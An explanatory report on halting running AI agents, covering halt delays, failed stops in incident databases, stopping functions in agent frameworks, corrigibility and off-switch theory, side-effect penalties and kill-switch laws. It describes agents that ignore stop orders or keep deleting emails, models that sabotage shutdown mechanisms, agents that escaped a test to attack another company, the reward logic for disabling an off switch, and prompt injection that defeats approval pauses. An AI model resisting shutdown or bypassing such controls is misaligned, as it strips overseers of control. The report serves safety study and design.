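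Gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of any one safeguard. Suppose an operator has three independent safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous action in 20. Only one dangerous action in 8,000 would get past all three. But if somebody leaves all three switched off in one deployment out of 100, about one dangerous action in 100 would get through across all deployments, roughly 80 times as many. Improving the safeguards would barely change that figure, because nearly all the failures would come from deployments where they were off.

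Anthropic now asks its outside testers to monitor every run in real time and to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies. An agent that was told it had no access might conclude that the internet it has found isn't real.

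## Getting a running agent to stop

When containment fails, the operator has to halt the agent while it is working. A halt has five stages. Someone notices that the agent has gone wrong, decides to stop it and sends an order. The order then has to reach every part of the system that is still running, and the actions the agent has already sent off have to finish. Delay at any stage lets more actions take effect:

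further actions = actions per second × total delay in seconds

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second. Its operator needs 40 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to decide what to do and 5 to find the stop button. The stop command takes 10 seconds to reach the agent, and the last actions take 5 more to finish. In those 90 seconds, another 180 actions take effect. Eliminating the time spent finding the button would prevent only 10 of them, while running the agent at half speed would prevent 90.

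The formula counts actions and doesn't measure harm. Another 180 web searches may do no damage, whereas the PocketOS agent did most of its damage with one deletion. The rate also has to include every agent involved. A hundred agents working at that speed would take 18,000 further actions in the same 90 seconds.

### Noticing and deciding

In the Hugging Face incident, the first two stages took the most time, so a faster way to stop the agents would have made almost no difference. By OpenAI's account, about seven weeks passed between the first signs of trouble in late May and 19 July, when the company began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

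People often see a problem and still don't stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technology, cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of landings when their approach is unstable, although they are supposed to do so every time. OpenAI's on-call staff similarly left the tests running after the June alert.

OpenAI now expects staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so staff could not have shown it to be false, and the rule would have called for a pause. But the rule would have applied only if a person or program had classed the alert as severe, and in June few people understood what the message board meant. OpenAI also says it has made clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting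 it.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Added to the 30 minutes for the pause itself, that means up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause, enough time for 7,200 actions at two a second. An hour would have been quick enough in July, if OpenAI is right that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, but far too slow for PocketOS, whose data disappeared in nine seconds. Hugging Face has also shortened the time between detection and alert, and now aims to page someone within minutes of a severe signal on any day of the week.

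Only an automatic halt can stop an agent within seconds. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. If an agent takes two actions a second, that gives at most two seconds' warning, which is enough for a program to act on but too short for a person. OpenAI says it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

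The main drawback of letting a monitor stop agents is false alarms. A monitor that checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would interrupt legitimate work 100 times a day. An operator might accept that if the agents could easily resume, but not if stopping halfway through a task caused damage.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 a director of AI alignment at Meta was using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, to sort through her Gmail inbox. She had told the agent to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. By her account, the inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the conversation, and it dropped this instruction when it did. The agent began deleting emails in bulk.

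Wang and colleagues report that the user saw the agent deleting emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer and end the process by hand, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

She noticed and decided quickly, but the order had no effect. A stop message is more text for the model to read. A harness may hold it back until the current round of work is over, and the model may carry on even after the message arrives. Ending the process works whatever the model writes, as Perez points out, because it stops the software that carries out the model's requests.

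Read-only access to Gmail would also have protected the inbox, even after the agent had lost its instruction.

### Failed stops in 695 incidents

The OpenClaw case is one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for known agent products, a tag marking agents, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the reports behind each candidate and excluded 255, mostly because no real agent was involved or because the agent had caused no actual failure.

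The researchers developed their 12 types of failure from the incidents, starting with a random sample of 200 and revising the definitions over more than 16 rounds. Two of them independently classified a fifth of the incidents to check that they applied the types consistently. Four of the types concern stopping an agent or repairing what it did.

| Type of failure | What it means | Incidents | Person involved at each step | Agent largely on its own |
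|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no time to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo the action or put it right | 42 | 22 | 20 |

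One incident can appear in several rows, so the totals can't be added together. They also can't be converted into rates, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble. Public databases over-represent severe failures, consumer products and stories in English, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally.

The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 altogether, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

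The study's definition of an agent is also broad. One of the 81 control failures involved an Amazon Alexa speaker in Germany that began playing music at full volume at two in the morning. Its owner was away and couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until police entered the flat and unplugged it. This incident has little in common with a coding agent deleting a database, except that the usual controls didn't work in either case.

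The clearest pattern is in the second row, where agents working largely alone account for 35% of all incidents but 90% of those that left no time to intervene. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common such failures are, and journalists' choices about what to report could explain part of the difference. But some difference is to be expected, because an agent working alone can do more before anyone checks on it.

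People who regained control usually did so through something other than the interface they had used to instruct the agent, such as a second device or an administrator. Even then, stopping the agent may take several attempts. An Australian telecommunications company's automated system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and ending the program would not have recalled those already on the road.

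### Pause, cancel and timeout functions

Many developers build their harnesses with ready-made frameworks that include stopping functions. These functions can pause the agent until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or end it after a set time. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether they hold back actions in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

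None of the six frameworks met all four of Khan's conditions. First, no action covered by a pause should take place while the run waits for approval. Second, a rejected action should never happen. Third, resuming a run should not repeat an action. Fourth, once the framework has reported that a run is cancelled or out of time, the run should have no further effect.

The basic tests used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Khan wrote very small workflows in which each "action" added a line to a log, then checked whether the line appeared before or after the stop.

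The most common fault involved actions that run in parallel. Suppose an agent tries, in a single step, to refund a customer and to email them that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund for approval but sends the email in the meantime. If a manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it. Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that can require approval before an action. CrewAI offers only a review afterwards.

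Cancellation failed for a different reason. Frameworks often run a tool in a separate thread, which works independently of the rest of the program. Cancelling can make the main program stop waiting for the tool while the tool keeps running, so its action takes effect after the user sees that the run is cancelled. Some timeouts failed in the same way. One framework avoided this by not allowing timeouts on tools it couldn't cancel. Some frameworks also restart a whole step when a paused run resumes, so anything the agent did in that step before the pause happens twice.

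With real models running the unmodified frameworks, an action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. This happened every time a model planned actions in parallel. In realistic customer-service tasks, however, models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, so 18% is a poor estimate for ordinary use. An attacker could still exploit the fault, because Khan found that prompt injection reliably made models plan actions in parallel.

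Khan accepts that the frameworks never formally promised any of this, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what the functions do and what their names and documentation imply. A developer may want unrelated work to continue during a pause, but the mismatch still matters to the manager who clicks "reject" and assumes that nothing has happened.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. It holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, and blocks repeats and any action that arrives after a cancellation. It stopped every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. But it can only stop actions that reach it, so the operator must make sure that no tool can bypass it.

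### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to ask the model to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how well that works. Each agent had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory and workload, and write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice instructing any automated agent to stop, issue no further commands and report back. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

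OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. None of their final messages mentioned the notice when it was in the output. When it came as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the notice in the output.

In another experiment, the server displayed a notice forbidding automated access as soon as the agent connected. Across four models, agents withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. GPT-4o mini withdrew every time, although it never stopped once it had started work. This resembles the momentum effect that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well in the middle of a task, but Gemini was an exception, withdrawing in only 11 of 20 runs at the start. With so few runs the difference could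 be chance, but it doesn't support a general rule.

Munirathinam then added a small program to the harness that checked every tool result for the notice and ended the loop when it found one. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were Gemini's. The perfect score is expected, since the program cannot fail to end the loop once the notice reaches it, as Munirathinam acknowledges. But the program works whether or not the model is willing to stop, at least for actions that go through that loop.

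Most of the models in these experiments are old, and the main task was harmless. An agent that finishes checking disk space after a request to stop has done no damage, and it might be more likely to stop if it were deleting files. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that agents respond to interruptions better than to many other safety demands. In simulated tasks with 12 agents, failure to respond to an interruption was among the less frequent of 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour.

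An agent also has a good reason to ignore a stop notice in a tool's output, because the notice looks exactly like prompt injection. If the agent obeyed every such notice, anyone could disable it by leaving the right words on a web page. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A halt should therefore come through a channel where the harness can check who sent it.

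### Agents that accept being stopped

In experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

An agent can behave like this without wanting to survive, because staying switched on, like having credentials or internet access, is useful for almost any goal. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues named the opposite property corrigibility. A corrigible agent cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though its goal gives it a reason to resist. They also wanted the agent to avoid deceiving or manipulating its makers, to repair its safety mechanisms or report that they are broken, and to make sure that any agents it builds are corrigible too.

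A small example shows why this is hard to achieve with rewards. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its stop button. There is a 20% chance that someone will press it, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximises points will disable it.

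The agent's designers could reward it for being stopped, but with a reward of 20 points its best plan would be to get someone to press the button. If they set the reward at exactly 10, the same as it would earn by continuing, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the press. Soares and colleagues studied this method, called utility indifference, and found it inadequate because an agent that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable came loose and repairing it lost the agent a tenth of a point, the agent would leave it loose.

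Perez summarises later theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents whose choices meet some modest-looking conditions will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. A large penalty for disobedience doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop order will ignore it when the task is worth 2,000. Benavoli and colleagues, whom Perez also cites, conclude that designers would have to rank the stop order above every other objective instead of giving it a point value.

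These results concern agents that consistently maximise a score, and it is unclear how closely today's language models fit that description. The models that ignored Munirathinam's notices carried on with a short job without trying to disable anything. The theory is more relevant to a system that pursues its goals more consistently and understands how its operators could stop it.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the narrower problem of how interruptions affect what an agent learns from experience. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. On rainy days, a person stops the robot when it goes out and brings it back in. The robot could learn that going outside earns little reward and stay indoors even when the weather is dry.

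They call a learning agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it comes to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action as follows:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the value of the best action in the new situation
- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes next

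Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of future rewards. Suppose that carrying boxes is worth 10, sorting them indoors is worth 6 and being brought back in is worth 0. Let γ be 1, and let stepping outside earn no reward. If a person interrupts half of the trips, Sarsa values going outside at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, whether or not the person allowed it, so it still values the trip at 10.

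Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but can be modified to be. They also showed that an idealised agent that can learn any of a very broad class of environments could be made safely interruptible.

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and that the agent can always get from any of them to any other, so no interruption can do permanent damage. The agent must also keep trying every action, and some interruptions must fail to take effect so that it can learn what would have happened without them. Even under these conditions, the result holds only as the agent's experience grows without limit.

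More importantly, the proof assumes that the interruption succeeds in taking control of the robot for a while, and it covers only what the robot learns from being interrupted. It doesn't show that an agent able to plan ahead and understand its stop button would leave the button alone, and it would not have helped the owner of the Gmail inbox.

The idea still matters for training language models, although the proof for Q-learning does not carry over directly because developers generally use methods that learn from what the model actually did. If a grader gives every halted run a score of zero, training could teach a model to avoid whatever leads people to halt it, including being noticed. A developer could leave halted runs out of the scoring, but training would then no longer discourage the behaviour that led someone to halt those runs.

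### Where a system can be interrupted

Even a perfectly cooperative model is only one part of a running system. Perez argues against thinking of an agent as having a single stop button, because its developer, the company deploying it and its infrastructure provider can each stop only part of it. The possible measures range from revoking its identity and credentials, through taking away its tools, to shutting down the hardware, but each leaves something running.

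| Where someone intervenes | Who can usually do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that hosts it | Programs the agent has already started |
| The harness | The operator | Commands already sent, scheduled jobs and other agents |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | Work that needs no login or uses another one |
| An outside service, such as a mail provider | The service's owner | The agent's work everywhere else |
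| Hardware or network | The data centre or cloud provider | Programs on machines elsewhere |

The Hugging Face incident involved several of these gaps. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its servers, but the agents kept running at OpenAI. Stopping the model at OpenAI would not have removed the programs that agents had placed on Hugging Face's servers. The agents also had trouble stopping each other. One complained on the message board that another agent's programs were still running on the servers and blocking its work: "They ignored our pause requests."

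Switching off a model stops many agents at once, including those working as intended. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 cases of harm from the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of the cases, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, cases involving agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while cases of harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked clear legal authority to intervene. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on how the language models read news reports.

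Few laws deal with stopping a running agent. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to be able to stop something, and only three of those apply to a system in operation.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A draft dated 13 July covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power.

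Under that draft, a company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, so some halts could be narrower than Anthropic's withdrawal in June. The Department of Homeland Security would consider requiring a graduated set of measures: slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Slowing an agent to a tenth of its speed would give people ten times as long to decide what to do before it took a given number of actions.

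The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a serious incident. The draft defines such incidents to include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The order would stay in force during any appeal, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

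The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a covered incident. The government could reply that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since attacking another company was not part of the test.

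An agent can also act faster than the government could use the emergency power. The government could use it only after determining that an incident had occurred, and a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. For the first minutes or hours, stopping the agent would still be up to the company running it.

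## Side effects and half-finished work

Halting an agent prevents its next action but doesn't undo its earlier ones. An agent halfway through a task may have deleted the old version of a file but not yet written the new one, or taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another. These steps are harmless if the agent finishes but can do damage if it stops partway.

### Measuring side effects

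A side effect is a change an agent makes besides the result people asked for. Identifying one requires comparing the world with a baseline, usually what the world would have been like had the agent done nothing. Suppose an agent tidies a shared folder while an employee deletes a report from it. The missing report is not a side effect, because it would be missing even if the agent had never run.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put a number on side effects so that developers could train agents to avoid them. At every step, the agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty:

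r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters. The penalty applies to intended changes too. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so it will make one only if the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking them. But an agent crossing a room can avoid the penalty for breaking a vase by walking round it, which takes only a little longer.

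Their measure of d, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

- s is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline state.
- x stands for each possible state in turn, N is the number of states, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- R(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. It is the average value of γⁿ on the best route, where n is the number of steps and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1, R(s, x) is simply the chance of ever getting there.
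- max(…, 0) ignores states that have become easier to reach.

A room with one vase and four places where the agent can stand has eight states, four with the vase intact and four with it broken. If γ is 1, an agent that has done nothing can reach all eight, since it could still break the vase later. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only four, so d is 4/8, or 0.5. With two vases, d is 0.5 after breaking one and 0.75 after breaking both.

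A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The penalty is at its maximum whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so after the first it has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability is better because the penalty rises with each broken vase, though in this example it also levels off quickly. Each further vase halves the number of states the agent can reach, so the tenth adds only about 0.001 to the penalty.

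Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

- s is the current state, a is the action the agent is considering, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
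- r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Later rewards count for slightly less.
- Σ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count as positive.
- λ is a number the designer chooses. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

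Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the auxiliary goals' units. Suppose there are two such goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes them to 4 and 12 has a penalty of 6 + 2 = 8 and a scale of 20. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the agent loses about 0.27 points.

The auxiliary goals don't have to reflect anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect in a small simulated world. This works because many goals depend on the same things. For example, a robot that has broken a factory's equipment can no longer make most of the products anyone might want.

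Penalising an agent for gains as well as losses in its ability to pursue goals can discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In one set of tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone.

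Both groups tested their methods in tiny grid worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and nobody could list the states of a company's bank account, inbox and ledger. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes attainable utility preservation more flexible by allowing any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusting λ while the agent runs. Its guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so it is more useful against frequent small harms than against a single disastrous deletion like the one at PocketOS.

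### Why "do nothing" can be a bad baseline

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including change that other people want. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another simulation, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back on the belt to break, as it would have without them.

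Both papers avoid these problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. But in the middle of a task, doing nothing may be the worst thing an agent can do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it lets go of the wheel on a bend, the car crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect.

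Attainable utility preservation can do even worse here, because it penalises the agent for steering. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the car stays on the road and 1 if it crashes. Steering changes each by 9, for a total of 18. The formula divides this by the goals' total value after a crash, which is 2, and multiplies the result by λ. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses about 6 points for steering and none for letting go. It may still steer if it expects to gain more than that by finishing the journey, but the penalty favours letting go.

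A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a default is hard to define without tailoring it to each task. Software agents have the same problem. Doing nothing is harmless while an agent is waiting for work, but if it has locked a database to update it, doing nothing keeps everyone else out.

Comparing only one step can also miss delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent had two chances to disable its off switch before the switch ended the run. If it did nothing the first time, it could still disable the switch the second time, so disabling it immediately seemed to make little difference. With their default settings and staying on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling it immediately would be 1 instead of 250. A version of the agent that compared only one step failed the test for this reason.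 They address this by simulating several further steps of inaction after each choice.

### A payment run halted partway

Suppose a company's agent has to pay 1,000 suppliers $2,000 each. To save time, it sends each payment without waiting for the bank to confirm the previous ones, and it will update the ledger only at the end. When someone halts it, the bank has confirmed 430 payments, and the agent has sent another 12 whose outcome is unknown. It has not started on the remaining 558, and the ledger still lists all 1,000 invoices as unpaid.

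At least $860,000 has left the company's bank account, and another $24,000 may have, but the ledger shows no payments. An employee who relied on the ledger would see nothing wrong in it and would overestimate both the company's cash and its debts by at least $860,000.

If someone restarts the agent, it may look in the ledger for unpaid invoices. It would find 1,000 and pay the first 430 suppliers again. Giving it the bank's list of confirmed payments would prevent this, but would not show whether the 12 uncertain payments went through. If nine went through and three failed, sending all 12 again would overpay nine suppliers by a total of $18,000, while sending none would leave three suppliers unpaid. The company would have to wait for the bank to report on each payment, unless the bank can recognise and ignore a repeated one.

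Stopping the agent does harm even if nobody restarts it. The 558 other suppliers are still unpaid, and some may charge late fees or hold back deliveries. The longer the ledger stays wrong, the more likely someone is to act on it, for example by paying an invoice by hand because it is wrongly listed as overdue.

Letting the agent continue may not be safe either. Whoever halted it may have noticed a suspicious account number, in which case the next 558 payments could go to a thief. The agent may also have mistaken the missing confirmations for failures, and would then send those 12 payments again even without a restart.

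The harm depends on when the halt comes:

| When the halt comes | Payments made | Payments in the ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | 0 | 0 | No harm beyond the delay |
| Partway through, as above | 430 to 442 | 0 | A restart may pay at least 430 suppliers twice |
| After the last confirmation but before the ledger update | 1,000 | 0 | A restart may pay everyone twice |
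| After the ledger update | 1,000 | 1,000 | No harm |

Halting the agent is therefore harmless only at the very start or the very end of the run. The worst time to halt it is after it has made every payment, when it seems to have finished but has not.

The company could create more harmless stopping points by having the agent pay one supplier, wait for confirmation and update the ledger before paying the next. This would give 1,001 such points, one before the first payment and one after each ledger entry. Even an abrupt halt would leave at most one payment in doubt. If each payment took three seconds from start to finish, an operator would wait at most three seconds for a harmless stopping point, but the whole run would take 50 minutes. Working in batches of 50 would be faster and would still give 21 harmless stopping points.

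### When to stop

Let U be the value of letting the agent finish, which is negative if finishing would do more harm than good. Let c be the cost of stopping now, compared with stopping at a harmless point. Stopping is then worth −c, so the operator should stop the agent only if

U < −c

If stopping has no downside, c is zero and the operator should stop the agent whenever finishing would do more harm than good. If the downside is large, it can be better to let the agent finish a slightly harmful task than to stop it halfway.

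In practice, the operator has to estimate U. Suppose that finishing the payment run is worth $10,000 if the suppliers' account numbers are genuine. If a thief has changed them, the company loses the remaining $1,116,000. Stopping halfway costs $20,000 in late fees and staff time. If p is the probability that the account numbers are false, finishing is worth on average

U = (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $1,116,000

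This is below −$20,000 if p is more than about 2.7%. If stopping were free, the threshold would be about 0.9%. The cost of stopping triples the probability of theft needed to justify it, but the operator should still stop the agent at a 3% chance.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about U, the action's value to them. The person knows U, and switching off is worth zero.

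Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops the robot when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 1.6 by leaving the off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain over the better alternative is the smaller of the average benefit lost by switching off, which is 6 here, and the average harm done by acting immediately, which is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

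The paper sets the value of switching off at zero "without loss of generality". This is fair if the person accounts for the harm that stopping does. If switching off has a value of −c and the person stops the robot only when U is below −c, the theorem still holds. But a person who overlooks this harm will stop the robot whenever U is below zero. A manager makes this mistake by halting the payment agent over one small error, unaware of the uncertain payments and the outdated ledger.

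When the person would stop the robot, acting anyway costs the robot −U and letting the person stop it costs c. The robot therefore does better by bypassing the switch if the average harm in those cases is less than c. The table shows the average value of each choice for different costs of stopping:

| | Act immediately | Wait for a person who counts the cost | Wait for a person who overlooks the cost |
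|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is free | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Stopping costs 6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Stopping costs 6, and there is a 10% chance of disaster | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

In the second row, the robot loses 0.8 by waiting for the person who overlooks the cost, so it has a reason to disable the switch. In the third row, the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10, a 30% chance of being worth −4 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Waiting is now much better than acting because the person will prevent the disaster, even though they will sometimes stop the robot when they shouldn't.

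Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. They point out that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But the mistakes in their model are random and become rarer as more is at stake, whereas someone who overlooks the harm that stopping would do makes the same mistake every time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that, when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants. The second row of the table shows that this uncertainty isn't always enough.

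This doesn't justify agents overruling people who underestimate c. The robot in the game is given the exact value of c, but a real agent would have to estimate it using the same judgement that may already have failed. Claude Mythos 5, for example, produced many reasons to continue its attack. A better remedy is to tell the person what a halt would leave unfinished. The payment agent's stop button could show that 12 payments are unconfirmed and the ledger is out of date. A person who knew this would be less likely to stop the agent at the wrong time, and the agent would have less reason to resist.

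### Halting "in a safe state"

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

The rule does not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

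Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. Reaching one is fairly simple for some machines. An escalator is generally safe once it has stopped, although a sudden stop can injure riders. A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because its running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power could release toxic gas. Engineers therefore define the plant's safe state in advance and design automatic systems to reach it through a set sequence of steps. Machinery standards also distinguish between cutting the power immediately and first bringing the machine to a controlled stop.

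At any given moment, an agent that works across many systems may not be safe to stop. The payment agent can be stopped safely only when the bank's records and the ledger agree, and for most of its run they don't. The problem grows with the number of jobs. If an agent runs 20 independent jobs, and each is at a harmless stopping point 90% of the time, all 20 are at such a point only about 12% of the time. A halt at a random moment would therefore interrupt at least one job at an unsafe point about 88% of the time.

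The operator can often avoid leaving work half-finished by letting each job reach its own stopping point and not starting any new ones. The agent continues to act in the meantime, and the process takes longer if some jobs depend on others.

Leaving the system in a safe state also depends on where someone stops it and what they preserve. Perez notes that cutting the power may corrupt the logs, which in the payment example could be the only record of what the agent had sent. None of the laws Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would at least have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

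### Web agents interrupted mid-task

An agent that resumes after an interruption has to work out which of its earlier steps are still valid. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well web agents do this. The interruptions changed the user's request rather than telling the agent to stop, so the study is only indirect evidence about halts.

The researchers used 165 tasks on five simulated websites: a forum, a shop, a map, a code-sharing site and a shop's management system. They rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unnecessary condition. Partway through the task, the user sent a message correcting the request. By default, the message arrived when the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it had in an uninterrupted run. The agent then continued from where it was, and the researchers judged the result against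 the corrected request.

When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 44% and Haiku 4.5 38%. Three open models, from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, completed between 22% and 30%. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message.

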